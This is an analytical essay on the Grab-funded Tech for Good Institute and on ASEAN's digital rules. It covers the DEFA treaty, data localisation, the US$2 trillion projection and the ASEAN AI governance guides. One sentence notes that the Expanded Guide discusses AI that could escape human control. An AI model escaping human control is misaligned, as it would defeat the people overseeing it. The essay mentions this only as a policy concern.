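# The Tech for Good Institute on ASEAN's AI and Digital Economy Rules

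## The Institute and how ASEAN makes digital rules

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a group of eleven states with a secretariat in Jakarta. Since 2016 its governments have adopted several regional texts on personal data, cybersecurity, online trade and artificial intelligence. From 2023 to 2026 they negotiated the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a legally binding text covering the digital economy as a whole. The Tech for Good Institute (TFGI) is a non-profit think tank that comments on these texts and has helped with some of the meetings where officials discuss them. It focuses on the region's six largest economies, the SEA-6: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. It was founded by Grab, a ride-hailing, delivery and payments company that has a stake in the rules.

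### Grab's money and Grab's interest

Grab (2021) launched the Institute in Singapore on 4 October 2021 as a non-profit for research and dialogue on the region's digital economy. The same day, the Institute published its first report, written with the consultancy Bain & Company, on the effect of platforms that connect online orders to offline services, which is Grab's business. The founding document, the Tech for Good Institute's *Factsheet* (2021), uses the word "independent" in its description of the Institute. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo (2021), called the Institute "Grab's Tech for Good Institute" in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Launch*.

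The Asian Development Bank (ADB) describes the Institute as "seed funded by Grab" in its profile, *Tech for Good Institute*. Neither Grab's launch statement nor the Institute's *Factsheet* (2022) gives the amount. The Institute was still thanking Grab for its support in December 2023, and has since announced a research partnership with Grab and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. As of May 2022, the board had three directors, and its chairperson, Ilaria Chan, was also Grab's Group Advisor for Tech and Social Impact. The board supervised the Institute's finances and advised on its strategy.

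The Tech for Good Institute's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2023) does say in its acknowledgements that "Funders do not influence research findings or the insights and recommendations of research." The Institute describes no procedure there that would let an outsider check this assurance, which covers findings and recommendations but not the choice of subjects. A think tank can report honestly and still study mostly what its founder cares about. The 2021 factsheet already listed lowering barriers to digital trade among the regional challenges that the Institute meant to take up.

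Grab benefits financially from rules that make it easier to operate across borders, and the Institute recommends such rules. At the time of the launch, Grab operated in 428 cities in eight countries. Each difference between national rules on where it may store data, how it must identify customers and what a payment service needs to get a licence adds to its costs. The Tech for Good Institute's 2023 report says that digital businesses "often rely on a larger scale to be viable" and gives Grab as an example.

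None of this shows that the recommendations are wrong. Small exporters want the same thing, and so do Grab's competitors, including Sea Indonesia, whose chairman sat on the Institute's advisory board in 2022. The 2023 report also contains advice that a dominant platform might not welcome, such as a competition policy that keeps competition fair between large and small firms. It is sensible to treat the Institute as an informed party with a known leaning, and to look for outside evidence wherever its conclusions match Grab's interests, as they often do on regional digital rules.

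### Who is speaking

Three people have done most of the Institute's work on regional policy under their own names. Ming Tan, the founding executive director and now a senior fellow, came from the commercial arm of Singapore's intellectual property office. Keith Detros, the programme manager, writes on DEFA and technology regulation. He has almost a decade of experience in government affairs and policy research, according to ADB's contributor page *Keith Detros*. Citra Nasruddin, the programme director, previously worked in Indonesia's public sector and has expertise in fiscal policy and financial services, according to ADB's *Citra Nasruddin*.

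The Institute's reports and policy briefs carry no personal byline and present the organisation's own views, so they are the right source for TFGI's positions. Much else on its website comes from other people, whose views can easily be mistaken for the Institute's. The 2023 report on DEFA needs more care because it also summarises a conference. Where the Institute writes there that the private sector "noted" something, it is passing on what participants told it.

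Signed staff articles are good evidence of what the author thinks and of the Institute's general direction. For example, Detros's November 2025 article, *Substantial Conclusion, Substantial Work for ASEAN’s Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, set out what still had to happen before the treaty could take effect.

Under the Tech for Good Institute's *Writing Guidelines* (2024), guest articles must be shorter than 1,200 words and based on data, and the author is paid US$100. Would-be authors pitch a headline and a summary, and the editors choose which pieces to run, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Join Us in Shaping Insights*. An article on DEFA by Monchito Ibrahim, a former undersecretary in the Philippine technology department, ends with the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect" the Institute's. Some guests have a business interest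 in the subject. For one piece listed on the Tech for Good Institute's web page about the treaty, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, the Institute invited the Indonesian e-wallet company OVO to describe how the treaty would affect private firms. A guest article is worth citing for its author's argument and often for local detail, but as evidence of TFGI's position it shows only that the editors thought the piece worth publishing.

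The event summaries are the hardest to use because they list the speakers and then give "key takeaways" without attributing them to anyone. The last takeaway in *Governing AI in ASEAN*, the Tech for Good Institute's summary of a June 2024 panel, is that voluntary frameworks are a starting point and that "robust and enforceable" ones are becoming vital. Readers can't tell whether this was the view of all four panellists, one of them, or the person who wrote the summary. Anyone who took it for Institute policy would think the Institute was calling for binding AI rules, when in a report six months earlier it had asked that DEFA be based on principles "rather than a prescriptive treaty". Event summaries can show little more than that somebody raised a point at a particular event.

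### Roles near ASEAN

The Institute has no seat in any ASEAN negotiation, but it has a record of working alongside the negotiators. On 30 November 2023 the ASEAN Secretariat held its 10th Economic Community Dialogue, with Australian government support, to explain DEFA to outsiders just as talks were starting. The Institute was the knowledge partner for the event, which had more than 550 participants, in person and online (ASEAN, 2023). It then wrote up the discussion as its December report. In the report, the Institute thanks several organisations for sharing their insights, including four companies: Microsoft, Grab, VIDA and Macquarie. One of the four founded the Institute, and the chief executive of another, VIDA, had been on its advisory board in 2022. Some of the views the report presents as those of business therefore came from companies with ties to the Institute.

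The 11th dialogue, on 4 June 2024, was about AI governance. The Institute had a smaller part in it, with Ming Tan moderating a panel. The ASEAN Magazine lists Microsoft as a knowledge partner for the event.

The Institute's more recent roles are in business and academic circles. In 2026, the year the Philippines chairs ASEAN, it has been knowledge partner to the Philippine side of the ASEAN Business Advisory Council, which brings companies' views to ASEAN's leaders. According to the Institute's *Advancing Digital Integration for Shared Prosperity in Southeast Asia*, the work centres on AI adoption by small firms and on frameworks for governing technology. The Institute also leads the digital transformation workstream of the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit. According to its *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive*, the workstream belongs to ASEAN-ISIS, a network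 of the region's policy institutes; the Singapore Institute of International Affairs coordinates it, and the ASEAN Secretariat supports it. As workstream lead, the Institute presented findings on small firms and AI at the third summit, in Jakarta on 14 September 2026.

How much influence this gives the Institute is hard to judge from outside, but one piece of evidence suggests it has limits. In November 2025, two years after the first partnership and after fourteen rounds of talks, Detros was still asking for greater visibility into the draft articles of DEFA, and wrote that think tanks and industry associations were keen to preview them.

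### Consensus, guides and treaties

ASEAN has no parliament or regulator that could impose a digital rule on a member state. Article 20 of its Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making, so a single unwilling government can delay a text or get it weakened. Article 21 lets states carry out economic commitments at different speeds, an arrangement known as "ASEAN minus X", but only where there is a consensus to do so.

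Under these conditions, non-binding texts are the easiest to agree on. Ministers endorse a framework or guide, which needs no ratification, and each government or company uses the parts it finds useful. One example is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ministers endorsed in February 2024.

A binding agreement takes much longer. Officials settle the text, lawyers review it, and ministers sign it. Each state must then ratify or accept it under its own procedures and deposit a document confirming this with ASEAN's Secretary-General. Often the agreement enters into force only once every signatory has done so. Detros gives the example of the e-ASEAN Framework Agreement of 2000, which some countries ratified within a year while others took up to eight. The states have sometimes avoided the wait by writing a deadline into the text. Their agreements on trade in goods (2009) and trade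 in services (2020) were to enter into force within 180 days of signing. Detros doubts that such a clause would be easy to get for DEFA, given how unevenly prepared the members are.

How long each state needs depends on its domestic law. In the Philippines, Ibrahim explains, the foreign ministry must first classify the agreement as either a treaty, which the Senate must approve, or an executive agreement, on which the Senate has no vote. Ibrahim puts the range at six months to two years.

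Even then, a framework agreement may contain little that a company could rely on, because the detailed commitments come later, in protocols and annexes. In services, for example, ASEAN concluded a framework agreement in 1995, negotiated ten packages of commitments under it between 1997 and 2018, and replaced them all with a new agreement in 2020.

Enforcement is weak throughout. ASEAN has no court where a business could sue a government for ignoring its commitments. Only states can bring disputes over economic agreements, and the Charter sends unresolved ones to the leaders' summit, which again decides by consensus. The Secretariat can monitor compliance and publish its findings. Detros suggests that the Secretariat's monitoring directorate, which already reports on economic integration, should track DEFA too. This would show which states are behind but would not oblige them to catch up.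 In practice, a regional rule takes effect when national legislatures and agencies change their own rules to match.

### The texts before DEFA

The Tech for Good Institute traces the earlier digital instruments in its 2023 report. The main ones are these:

- **2016:** Framework on Personal Data Protection, a set of non-binding principles for national and regional measures.
- **2017:** Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy for 2017 to 2020, with a later update for 2021 to 2025.
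- **2018:** Framework on Digital Data Governance, which sets priorities for the handling of data over its whole life and for its movement across borders.
- **2019:** Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in force from 2021.
- **2021:** Data Management Framework and Model Contractual Clauses. The clauses are ready-made terms that companies can put into a contract when one sends personal data to another in a different country.

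Only the electronic commerce agreement is a treaty. The rest are principles, plans or templates, and the model clauses bind a company only if it signs a contract that contains them. In 2021 ASEAN endorsed the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap, a plan for a region-wide digital economy. According to Ibrahim, the roadmap directed members to begin the DEFA negotiations. Ibrahim dates it to 2022, but the Institute's date of 2021 is correct. The list has since grown, mostly with items on AI. The regional entries in the ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026) include the AI guide and its expansion to generative AI, a working group, a roadmap for responsible AI and an AI safety network.

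### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

The same ASEAN Secretariat publication, to which Google staff contributed, repeats a modelled estimate by the research firm Nextrade Group that diverging standards and requirements to keep data inside a country could add US$68 billion in avoidable trade costs. If the problem is real, governments can reduce it in several ways, but writing about ASEAN tends to use the terms for them interchangeably.

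Electronic invoices illustrate the difference. A furniture maker in Thailand might sell chairs to a shop in Malaysia and send the invoice as a data file. The two countries' tax offices require different information in different formats, and both require proof that the file is genuine.

**Harmonisation** means making the rules the same, or nearly so. Thailand and Malaysia would adopt one format and one list of required fields, and the furniture maker would produce one kind of invoice for both countries. At least one government would have to give up its current rule.

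**Interoperability** means making different systems work together. Thailand and Malaysia would each keep their own format and agree which fields correspond, so that software could convert the file. No law has to change, but someone has to build the converter and keep it up to date. Interoperability also fails where one country's rule has no counterpart in the other, for example if one country forbids the data to leave.

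**Mutual recognition** means that one country accepts another's tests, certificates or approvals. If a provider approved in Thailand had verified the invoice, Malaysia would accept it without checking again, even if Malaysia had a different standard for approving providers. This requires little technical work, but it does require trust in a foreign authority, and regulators in ASEAN countries are at very different stages of development.

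Authors on the Institute's site combine the three. Ibrahim would start with common standards for electronic products and mutual recognition of electronic certificates, and leave interoperable payment systems to a more ambitious version of the treaty. In its 2023 report, the Institute says digital identities should be both mutually recognisable and interoperable. Electronic invoicing was at an early stage when that report came out. Singapore and Thailand had voluntary systems, and Malaysia expected to pilot one in 2024. Payments were further along, as Singapore and Thailand had already linked their real-time retail payment systems so that customers in one country could send money to the other.

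## The Digital Economy Framework Agreement and the case for gradual alignment

Electronic invoices and payments are one of nine subjects that governments planned to cover in DEFA. ASEAN (2023) listed them in the negotiating framework that its Economic Community Council endorsed on 3 September 2023:

- digital trade, meaning electronic documents and compatible procedures for goods that cross a border
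- cross-border e-commerce, including digital goods and services
- payments and e-invoicing
- digital identity and authentication that states can recognise across borders
- online safety and cybersecurity
- cross-border data flows and data protection
- competition policy
- cooperation on emerging topics such as AI
- movement and training of digital workers

Under the framework, negotiators were to consider these subjects, but it committed no one to anything on them. Negotiators were to finish by the end of 2025 and produce an agreement that would be "structurally flexible" to suit each state's readiness.

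In October 2025, after fourteen rounds under Thailand's leadership, ministers announced the "substantial conclusion" of the talks, meaning that they agreed on the main points but did not yet have a final text. Detros lists the areas of broad agreement as talent mobility, emerging technologies, competition, online safety and cybersecurity, and source code, which was not on the 2023 list. Trade agreements that cover source code usually stop governments from demanding a foreign company's program code as a condition of doing business. Detros's list does not include data flows, though it may be incomplete.

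Delegates were still negotiating several articles in March 2026, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld. Economic ministers met in Cebu in May and told the negotiators to resolve the remaining issues, according to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN concludes negotiations for landmark digital economy pact* (2026). The negotiators finished in Manila at the end of May.

Ministers signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026. It will enter into force 180 days later, on 13 May 2027, and replace the 2019 Agreement on Electronic Commerce, according to a statement by Singapore's trade ministry reported in Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). The ministry had also said that the text would be published at the signing, but it was still unpublished on 15 November, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). This Taiwanese news report compares two agencies' accounts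 of the Philippine trade secretary's speech. One agency lists data protection, online scams and electronic waste among the areas the treaty covers, while the other lists electronic payments and data flows. Until the text is published, any account of what DEFA obliges a state to do rests on descriptions like these.

### Why the Institute wanted alignment in stages

The Tech for Good Institute argued for a gradual approach in December 2023, when the talks had barely begun. Its argument starts from the view that ASEAN's members differ too much for a single set of detailed rules.

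Some states are much more ready than others to connect their digital economies. The Institute's main evidence is the 2021 ASEAN Digital Integration Index, which scores ten states on how far they have carried out agreed digital measures. The index has six pillars, and the gap between the best and worst scores varies considerably among them.

| Pillar | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
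| Data protection and cybersecurity | Myanmar, 20.41 | Malaysia, 91.27 | 70.86 |
| Digital trade and logistics | Myanmar, 18.51 | Thailand, 83.34 | 64.83 |
| Digital payments and identities | Philippines, 31.89 | Brunei, 87.56 | 55.67 |
| Institutions and infrastructure | Laos, 38.27 | Singapore, 90.36 | 52.09 |
| Digital skills and talent | Myanmar, 19.58 | Singapore, 63.79 | 44.21 |
| Innovation and entrepreneurship | Laos, 36.91 | Singapore, 71.08 | 34.17 |

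The Institute concludes that states must narrow the gap in data protection and cybersecurity before their systems can work together. For example, if Malaysia lets companies keep its citizens' records in Myanmar, or accepts digital identities that Myanmar has issued, a security failure in Myanmar also affects Malaysia.

The Tech for Good Institute printed these scores with some errors. Three rows are labelled "Lao PDR". Singapore and Vietnam are otherwise missing and the rows are in alphabetical order, so the second of the three must be Singapore and the third Vietnam. Four of the six regional averages also differ from the mean of the ten country scores. The largest error is in digital skills, where the printed average is 48.21 but the scores give 45.59. These errors don't affect the argument, because the averages for data protection and digital trade are correct and skills is the region's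 weakest pillar on either figure.

States also entered the negotiations with different commitments to other trading partners. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belonged to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact with countries around the Pacific, and the other six did not. Only Singapore had signed agreements devoted to the digital economy. Its partners were Chile, New Zealand, Australia, Britain and South Korea.

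National rules on data differ most sharply over localisation, the legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. The Tech for Good Institute sorts the SEA-6 into three groups, as their rules stood in 2023:

- The Philippines and Singapore let data, including personal data, leave the country freely.
- Malaysia and Thailand allow transfers on certain conditions.
- Indonesia and Vietnam require companies to keep some data at home, and cite public and national security as the reason.

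On this account, a hotel-booking company with a single customer database in Singapore could keep its Philippine customers' records there without further steps. It would have to meet conditions before adding Thai or Malaysian customers, and in Indonesia and Vietnam it might also have to pay for local storage.

The Institute could have said more about the difference between a country's readiness, which the index measures, and its policy on data leaving the country. Indonesia scores 78.43 on data protection and cybersecurity and the Philippines 72.49, so they are about equally ready, yet their rules on data leaving the country are opposite. Training and technical help might bring Myanmar closer to Malaysia in readiness, but they would do little to change Indonesia's rule, because it is a policy choice.

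The Institute proposes an order of work based on these differences. Where states already agree, DEFA should align their rules and put them into effect early. On other issues, it should state shared principles and the outcomes states want, set up ways to cooperate, and leave governments "ample policy space" to choose their own methods. Digital trade rules could be aligned early because ASEAN's free trade area and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a wider Asia-Pacific trade agreement, already contain commitments to build on. Recognition of digital identities would need more discussion, so states would begin with common values.

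The report describes the trusted free flow of data as "integral" to DEFA's goal and warns that localisation laws would dampen it. But the SEA-6 clearly disagree on data transfers, to which they take three different approaches. Under the Institute's own method, data flows would therefore get principles and cooperation first, and common rules later, if at all.

### How binding a flexible treaty can be

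A flexible treaty may give a state extra time to take on the same obligation as everyone else, or it may let the state decide what the obligation requires. Extra time does limited damage, because other governments can hold the state to the rule once it joins. Letting the state decide what the rule requires does more damage, because violations become harder to prove. For example, if a government has promised only to support trusted data flows in a way that suits local conditions, its neighbours will struggle to show that it has broken the promise.

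The Institute asked for both kinds of flexibility. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, mostly describes the signed treaty as flexible about timing, since states that are ready can start on specific initiatives and others can join later. In Cepeda's report, Gan gives the example of data transfers, which willing countries could allow among themselves in a particular sector, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

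If that is how the treaty works, Indonesia or Vietnam could stay out of every data initiative and keep its localisation rules without breaching the treaty. Even a state that joined might be able to keep such rules under the national security safeguard. This falls short of the "unified, rules-based digital market" that Satvinder Singh, ASEAN's deputy secretary-general for the economic community, promised in GovInsider's *ASEAN’s digital economy framework to cement regional integration*. Gan's account is probably more reliable, since Singh spoke before the signing and Gan after it.

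There is still a good case for the gradual approach. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a treaty that banned data localisation would have needed the consent of the governments that practise it. Smaller arrangements can also be useful on their own, as the payment link between Singapore and Thailand shows. But the approach is slow, as the 25 years ASEAN spent on trade in services show.

Flexibility therefore matters more for some of the nine subjects than for others. A state that is slow to accept electronic customs forms delays a benefit it probably wants, but a state that restricts data on principle may never join, and DEFA, as Gan describes it, does not seem to require it to.

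### DEFA and the tariffs of 2025

In *Can DEFA Future-Proof ASEAN's Digital Economy?*, Nasruddin, the Institute's programme director, expects more from the treaty's legal force. Nasruddin wrote it in August 2025, a few months after the United States announced tariffs of up to 49% on goods from six ASEAN countries. A disclaimer marks the views as the author's own.

Nasruddin argues that a tariff on electronics soon raises the cost of digital services, because cloud computing, online retail and automated factories all depend on affordable equipment. Trade disputes can then spread, and governments may respond with orders to store data locally, tougher licensing for foreign digital firms, or demands that companies hand over technology. Nasruddin calls this danger digital fragmentation and thinks DEFA can limit it in two ways. Shared standards for invoices, identities and customs declarations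 would let companies keep processing payments and filing forms while physical trade is disrupted. Legal commitments would also create economic and diplomatic consequences for a government that suddenly ordered data localisation or changed licences retroactively.

The argument holds only for measures that ASEAN's members take against one another. The United States is not a party to DEFA, and a common invoice format does not affect the price of imported servers. DEFA might discourage Indonesia or Vietnam from responding to an outside shock with restrictions that also hurt their neighbours. To do that, the treaty would need precise obligations and some penalty for ignoring them. ASEAN's system for settling economic disputes is weak, and Gan's account suggests that states can opt out of provisions on data, the subject of Nasruddin's main example.

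Nasruddin also writes that ASEAN's leaders signalled in September 2023 that they meant to include rules in the agreement like the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation and national-treatment principles. The first stops a country from favouring one trading partner over another, and the second stops it from favouring its own products over foreign ones. The negotiating framework that ASEAN endorsed that month contains neither principle, although it calls for a non-discriminatory approach to competition. Even if the final text includes both, they might not prevent data localisation, since a government can order both domestic and foreign companies to keep their data in the country.

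### Detros's concerns, a year later

When Detros listed the remaining work in November 2025, slow ratification was a prominent worry and a deadline seemed hard to get. DEFA apparently has one, which is better than Detros expected.

Some states may need longer than the 180-day deadline, though. Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a director in the Philippine trade department, told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. Ibrahim estimated that ratification would take six months to two years, so the deadline falls at the short end of that range. If the Philippines takes longer, DEFA might enter into force without binding it, or start later than planned, depending on the wording of the final clauses.

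There is little public sign yet of work on the protocols and annexes that Detros expected. Gan told reporters that officials were drawing up implementation plans and hoped to have a few projects ready when the treaty takes effect, with digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as candidates. Such projects among willing states could be useful quickly, but they would not give companies a schedule of commitments to check.

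Detros wanted the plan to specify in advance what officials would count as progress. Reports of the signing mention no indicators, though Kok Ping Soon, the head of the Singapore Business Federation, told Cepeda that success would depend on "what businesses experience on the ground".

Early signs from business are mixed. *Asean's digital economy pact promises to unlock US$2 trillion* (Goh, 2026) reported in September on a survey in which one firm in three had not heard of DEFA. Smaller companies may also lack the staff and expertise to use it, according to *Defa opens Asean opportunities for Singapore SMEs* (Yeo, 2026). Carmen Chan, a banker at OCBC, told Yeo that some transactions still need paper because legal recognition of electronic trade documents is uneven. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, has promised to work with other governments on practical guides for companies. Counting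 the states that legally accept each type of electronic document would provide one simple indicator of the sort Detros had in mind.

Business associations and think tanks wanted to see the draft articles, but governments did not grant the request. Liang (2026) reports in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* that in September 2026 civil society groups also called on ASEAN to release the text and to strengthen safeguards for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. Labour groups repeated the complaint about secrecy the day after the signing, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page. Publishing the text now would still help companies prepare and donors choose where to give technical help, but it would be too late for anyone who wanted to change it.

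### Where the advice suits platform companies

Besides common rules on data, identity and payments, other parts of the Tech for Good Institute's advice would also suit Grab. The Institute wants rules on digital trade to be "minimally restrictive" and wants states to recognise the results of each other's trials of new services, both of which would help a platform that runs in many countries. It also asks for consultation during every negotiating round, which favours organisations that can afford to send someone each time.

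European multinationals lobbied for some of the same things. In its own proposals for the DEFA text, the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025) asked for legal clarity and "business-friendly regulations", drawing on existing agreements, including the trans-Pacific pact that only four ASEAN states had joined. The Institute, by contrast, mainly recommends an agreement based on principles, with wide discretion for governments. Such an agreement would give companies less certainty than a treaty modelled on existing commitments, and would leave Indonesia and Vietnam free to keep the localisation rules that cost platforms money. If the Institute had simply been promoting Grab's interests, it would probably have asked for something stricter.

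A treaty that favours principles over detailed rules also places few detailed duties on companies. The Institute says DEFA should help people to find "sustainable and resilient livelihoods" and should benefit small firms as well as technology companies, but it makes no recommendation on the pay or conditions of the drivers and couriers on whom ride-hailing and delivery platforms depend. The omission began with ASEAN, whose nine subjects do not include labour standards, but the Institute could have pointed it out. The civil society groups later raised the protection of workers.

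### The US$2 trillion estimate

Almost everyone who writes in favour of DEFA cites the figure of US$2 trillion by 2030, which comes from a study that Boston Consulting Group prepared with Australian government support. A public summary appeared in October 2023, and an expanded version, *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2024), followed a year later.

The US$2 trillion figure refers to the total size of the region's digital economy. ASEAN cites the study for a doubling of potential value "from USD 1 trillion to USD 2 trillion in 2030", so about US$1 trillion depends on the treaty. *What is Asean’s Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (Yeo, 2026) gives the same baseline of almost US$1 trillion by 2030 if the economy stayed on its existing path.

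Writers at the Institute have described DEFA's projected effect inconsistently. The 2023 report correctly describes DEFA as doubling the projected value to US$2 trillion, but its introduction says DEFA would "unlock" the whole sum. Detros calls the US$2 trillion "added value", which is twice the effect the study projects. Nasruddin writes that a basic agreement could unlock up to US$1.6 trillion and that an ambitious one could "double that figure" to US$2 trillion, which is only a quarter more. The two numbers make more sense as totals. Against a baseline of US$1 trillion, the basic agreement would add about US$0.6 trillion and the ambitious one about US$1 trillion.

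The baseline now looks doubtful. The Tech for Good Institute took its estimate that the region's digital economy would reach US$1 trillion by 2030 without DEFA from the 2023 edition of a yearly report by Google, the Singapore state investor Temasek and Bain & Company. According to Cepeda, the same three organisations now expect the digital economy to pass US$1 trillion by 2035, and put it at US$368 billion in 2026. Their figure for 2023 was US$218 billion, so growth has averaged about 19% a year. It would have to average about 53% a year from 2026 to reach US$2 trillion by 2030.

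Boston Consulting Group may define the digital economy more broadly than they do, in which case the required growth would be lower. But the old forecast is still in use. According to 蕃新聞, the Philippine trade secretary, Cristina Roque, said at the signing that the digital economy was worth about US$1 trillion and could double by 2030. She was treating the projection for 2030 as the market's current size. By the end of 2030, DEFA will have been in force for little more than three and a half years.

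## The ASEAN AI Guide and proposals for compatible national AI rules

DEFA's negotiating framework includes AI only as a topic for cooperation. ASEAN's main text on AI is still its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, written chiefly for companies and other organisations that build or use AI. Governments may draw on the guide when they make policy, but it does not replace national law. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or filter, but not generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

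### What the Guide asks of companies

The Guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Its practical advice comes in a framework of four parts:

- **Internal governance:** who in the company answers for AI, and which decisions go up to a senior committee.
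- **Human involvement:** how much control a person keeps over decisions that the system makes or supports.
- **Operations management:** checks on data, models and performance, from the first plan to monitoring in daily use.
- **Communication:** telling people when they are dealing with AI, and giving them a way to complain or ask for a human review.

The Guide's part on human involvement comes closest to a rule. A company estimates how likely its system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then chooses one of three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses a prediction to make a diagnosis. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as in a partly self-driving car. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone, as when an algorithm recommends products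 to shoppers. ASEAN wants a human in the loop where harm would be both severe and likely. It also warns that people who review a usually accurate system can start approving its outputs out of habit.

This leaves a great deal for the company to decide. ASEAN sets no thresholds and says the definition of harm will vary by sector. The risk levels are also muddled. A system is minimal-risk if the likelihood and severity of harm are both low, and high-risk if either or both are high. Read literally, these definitions leave no room for the medium level, though ASEAN gives separate advice for it. Two careful companies could put the same credit-scoring model at different levels, and so could two governments that based their laws on the Guide.

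Six organisations supplied case studies, including Grab's Indonesian rival Gojek and two Singapore government bodies. Although the Guide is limited to traditional AI, one of the Singaporean cases covers government products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Development teams may experiment freely, but they need a central group's approval before testing a product on outside users and again before releasing it.

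### What ASEAN asked of governments

The Guide advises governments to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies apply the Guide, and teach the public about AI. The advice on start-ups encourages governments to make data protection law and AI policy consistent across borders, but none of the five recommendations is mainly about matching one country's rules to another's.

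For the region, ASEAN proposed setting up a working group, extending the Guide to cover generative AI, and collecting case studies. The working group now exists and deals with companies such as Microsoft and Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA. The extension, called the Expanded Guide, came out in January 2025.

In the Expanded Guide, ASEAN (2025) discusses six risks that the first Guide listed, including fabricated answers, deepfakes, copyright infringement and leaks of personal data. It also spends a page on longer-term dangers, such as AI that helps people make weapons or that escapes human control. The recommendations fall into nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, the labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and AI for public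 good.

This time ASEAN addresses its recommendations to regional officials and expressly leaves out advice to national policymakers. Regional officials might agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a developer should tell the companies that use its model, and which testing tools to prefer. Agreement would let a company prepare one set of facts for several regulators. But ASEAN presents these points as areas "to explore", and member states apply them voluntarily. ASEAN's roadmap for responsible AI from 2025 to 2030 builds on the first Guide and is meant to bring national AI efforts into line with wider commitments, including DEFA (ASEAN, 2025).

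### The Institute's coverage in 2024

In its summary of the June 2024 panel, the Tech for Good Institute recorded both the call for enforceable rules and the view that flexible approaches are "crucial" while ASEAN members differ so much in digital capability and regulatory maturity. The two views are compatible if voluntary rules come first and binding ones follow. The institute did not specify in the summary which duties should become binding, or whether ASEAN or national parliaments should impose them.

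In November 2024 the Institute published *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN*, a guest article by Nguyen Hoang Minh Ngoc of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The article takes much of its argument from *From Paper to Practice* by Fong (2024), an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre. Fong thanks Ming Tan of the Tech for Good Institute for comments on a draft and cites two of that institute's publications, so Nguyen's article is not fully independent support for its views.

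Fong names three obstacles to using the Guide, including cost and a shortage of talent. Companies would have to pay staff for risk management and compliance, and research on data protection suggests that the smallest firms pay the most per employee. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association, 41% of data privacy vacancies took more than three months to fill.

Uneven readiness is the third, and the evidence for it is weaker. Singapore's government ranks highest in the region on an index of readiness for AI, yet a Cisco survey rated only 48% of Singapore companies as fully or moderately prepared, against 71% in Indonesia. Fong notes that the survey measures how prepared managers feel. Singaporean managers may judge themselves more harshly. Cisco surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about small firms, which are Nguyen's main concern.

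Nguyen praises the Guide as especially useful to small firms without legal teams, but finds that these firms also have the most difficulty applying it. ASEAN itself acknowledges that a central AI ethics board may be too much for a small company.

Fong also proposes the remedies, which are temporary tax breaks, matching grants, and laws that deal with harm after it has happened. Fong suggests starting by adding clauses on AI-generated content to existing copyright law, which would be quicker than drafting a new act. Such laws depend on courts and police that can enforce them, and Fong accepts that for now they may suit only the more developed ASEAN members.

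Grants would help a small company follow the Guide but not cope with different rules in different countries. Laws on redress might add to the differences if each state wrote its own. Nguyen also pointed out that the Guide had no specific guidance on generative AI. The Expanded Guide added this guidance two months later, but it is mainly for officials and offers less to a shop owner who wants to use a chatbot.

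### The Institute's four priorities

The Institute addressed compatibility in a November 2025 policy brief, *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment*. The brief draws on the second edition of the Institute's annual governance report, *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6* (2025). The 2023 edition identified the main regulators of the digital economy, and the second examined how they govern and which policies they put first. In the brief, the Institute argues that no SEA-6 country can deal alone with deepfakes and disinformation, or with companies that move to wherever the rules are loosest. It proposes four priorities.

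The first proposal is to align national frameworks with the ASEAN AI Guide and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. States would harmonise their risk categories, incident responses and methods of assurance, meaning the tests that show outsiders a system is sound. They would have to agree which uses of AI are high-risk, which failures a company must report, and whose test results count. In its published summary, the Institute describes the goal as "interoperable" frameworks and the method as harmonisation, but doesn't say whether states should adopt the same categories or only work out how their different categories correspond. The ASEAN AI Guide can't settle this because its own risk levels are confused.

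The Institute next proposes guidelines for particular sectors, such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing. These may be easier to agree on, because specialised regulators already share many concerns. SEACEN (2026), a research and training centre for the region's central banks, advises its members to make AI part of their ordinary risk management. Regulators in each sector would still need to agree on a common form of impact assessment and on who receives the reports. The Institute wants governments and industry to write the guidelines together. The summary includes no role for patients, borrowers or workers, and leaves unclear whether a company could ignore the result. Grab, as a payments company, would have an interest in the finance guidelines.

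The Institute also wants joint training and regional certificates in AI skills, because 85% of organisations reported difficulty finding AI staff. The six governments would have to choose a syllabus and an examining body, and divide the cost. The summary doesn't cover whether a certificate would make it easier to work abroad. This matters to the governments paying for it, because a certificate accepted by every employer in the region could help Singapore recruit people trained by Indonesia or the Philippines.

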